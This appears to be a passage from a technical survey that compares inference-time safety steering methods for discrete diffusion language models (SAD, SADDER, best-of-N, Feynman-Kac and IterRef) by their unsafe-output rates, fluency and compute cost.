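| Method | Unsafe, toxic prompts | Unsafe, BeaverTails | Perplexity, toxic prompts | Model evaluations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
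| No steering | 38.6% | 38.6% | 21.1 | 32 |
| SAD | 32.4% | 27.1% | 29.3 | 32 |
| SADDER | 29.4% | 29.9% | 42.1 | 32 |
| SADDER with warm-up | 31.2% | 24.4% | 31.6 | 32 |
| Best of two | 30.6% | 32.1% | 20.9 | 64 |
| Feynman-Kac, two particles | 32.4% | 36.2% | 21.5 | 64 |
| Best of eight | 19.0% | 18.6% | 20.5 | 256 |
| Feynman-Kac, eight particles | 20.6% | 28.2% | 21.3 | 256 |

On toxic prompts, picking the better of two unsteered texts was about as safe as SADDER and preserved fluency, but it took twice the compute to generate. Feynman-Kac steering did no better than choosing among complete texts with the same number of evaluations. Scoring unfinished text seems to add little for outputs this short.

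If each candidate for a toxic prompt independently had a 38.6% chance of being unsafe, all eight would be unsafe for only about one in 2,000 prompts. The selected text was actually unsafe for 19.0% of prompts, so many prompts must produce unsafe text repeatedly, or the ratings of the classifier that selected the text must differ from Llama Guard's. With another model, UDLM, choosing among candidates did not improve on unsteered sampling at any budget, while SADDER lowered the unsafe rate from 68.5% to 45.9%.

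### Iterative refinement

A particle method can discard a bad text, but in a masked model it cannot normally change a word once the sampler has filled it in. IterRef, which Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Effective Test-Time Scaling of Discrete Diffusion Through Iterative Refinement*, introduced in November 2025, masks some of the words again and lets the model refill them. If r is the reward of the current text and r′ that of the revised one, IterRef accepts the revision with probability

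min(1, exp((r′ − r) / τ))

where τ sets how strict the test is. With τ = 0.1, it accepts a revision that lowers the reward by 0.1 about 37% of the time. These occasional backward steps keep it from getting stuck. Lee, Kim and colleagues prove that repeating the procedure leads to the prior times exp(r/τ), which is the posterior if r equals τ log p(y|x). The guarantee requires unlimited repetitions and the exact expected reward of an unfinished text, so it does not cover a short run with an ordinary classifier.

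A direct implementation with N candidates per revision needs 2N − 1 proposals. The practical version omits nearly half of these and does not have to run at every step. IterRef's revisions helped throughout the run, whereas SAD had little effect after the first quarter. This makes sense because SAD can influence only the remaining blanks, while IterRef can reopen any position.

The main toxicity test rewarded toxic text, so it measures how well the method steers but not how well it prevents harmful output. With LLaDA, IterRef achieved up to twice the reward of other methods, including Feynman-Kac steering, for the same amount of computation. When the reward was reversed to favor harmless text, Lee, Kim and colleagues report that IterRef scaled up to eight times faster than the alternatives. Their compute budgets include calls to both the reward model and the generator, which makes the comparison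 fairer than counting generator runs alone. However, the score is the same reward that guided the sampler, and the SAD experiments show how much a second judge can change the result.
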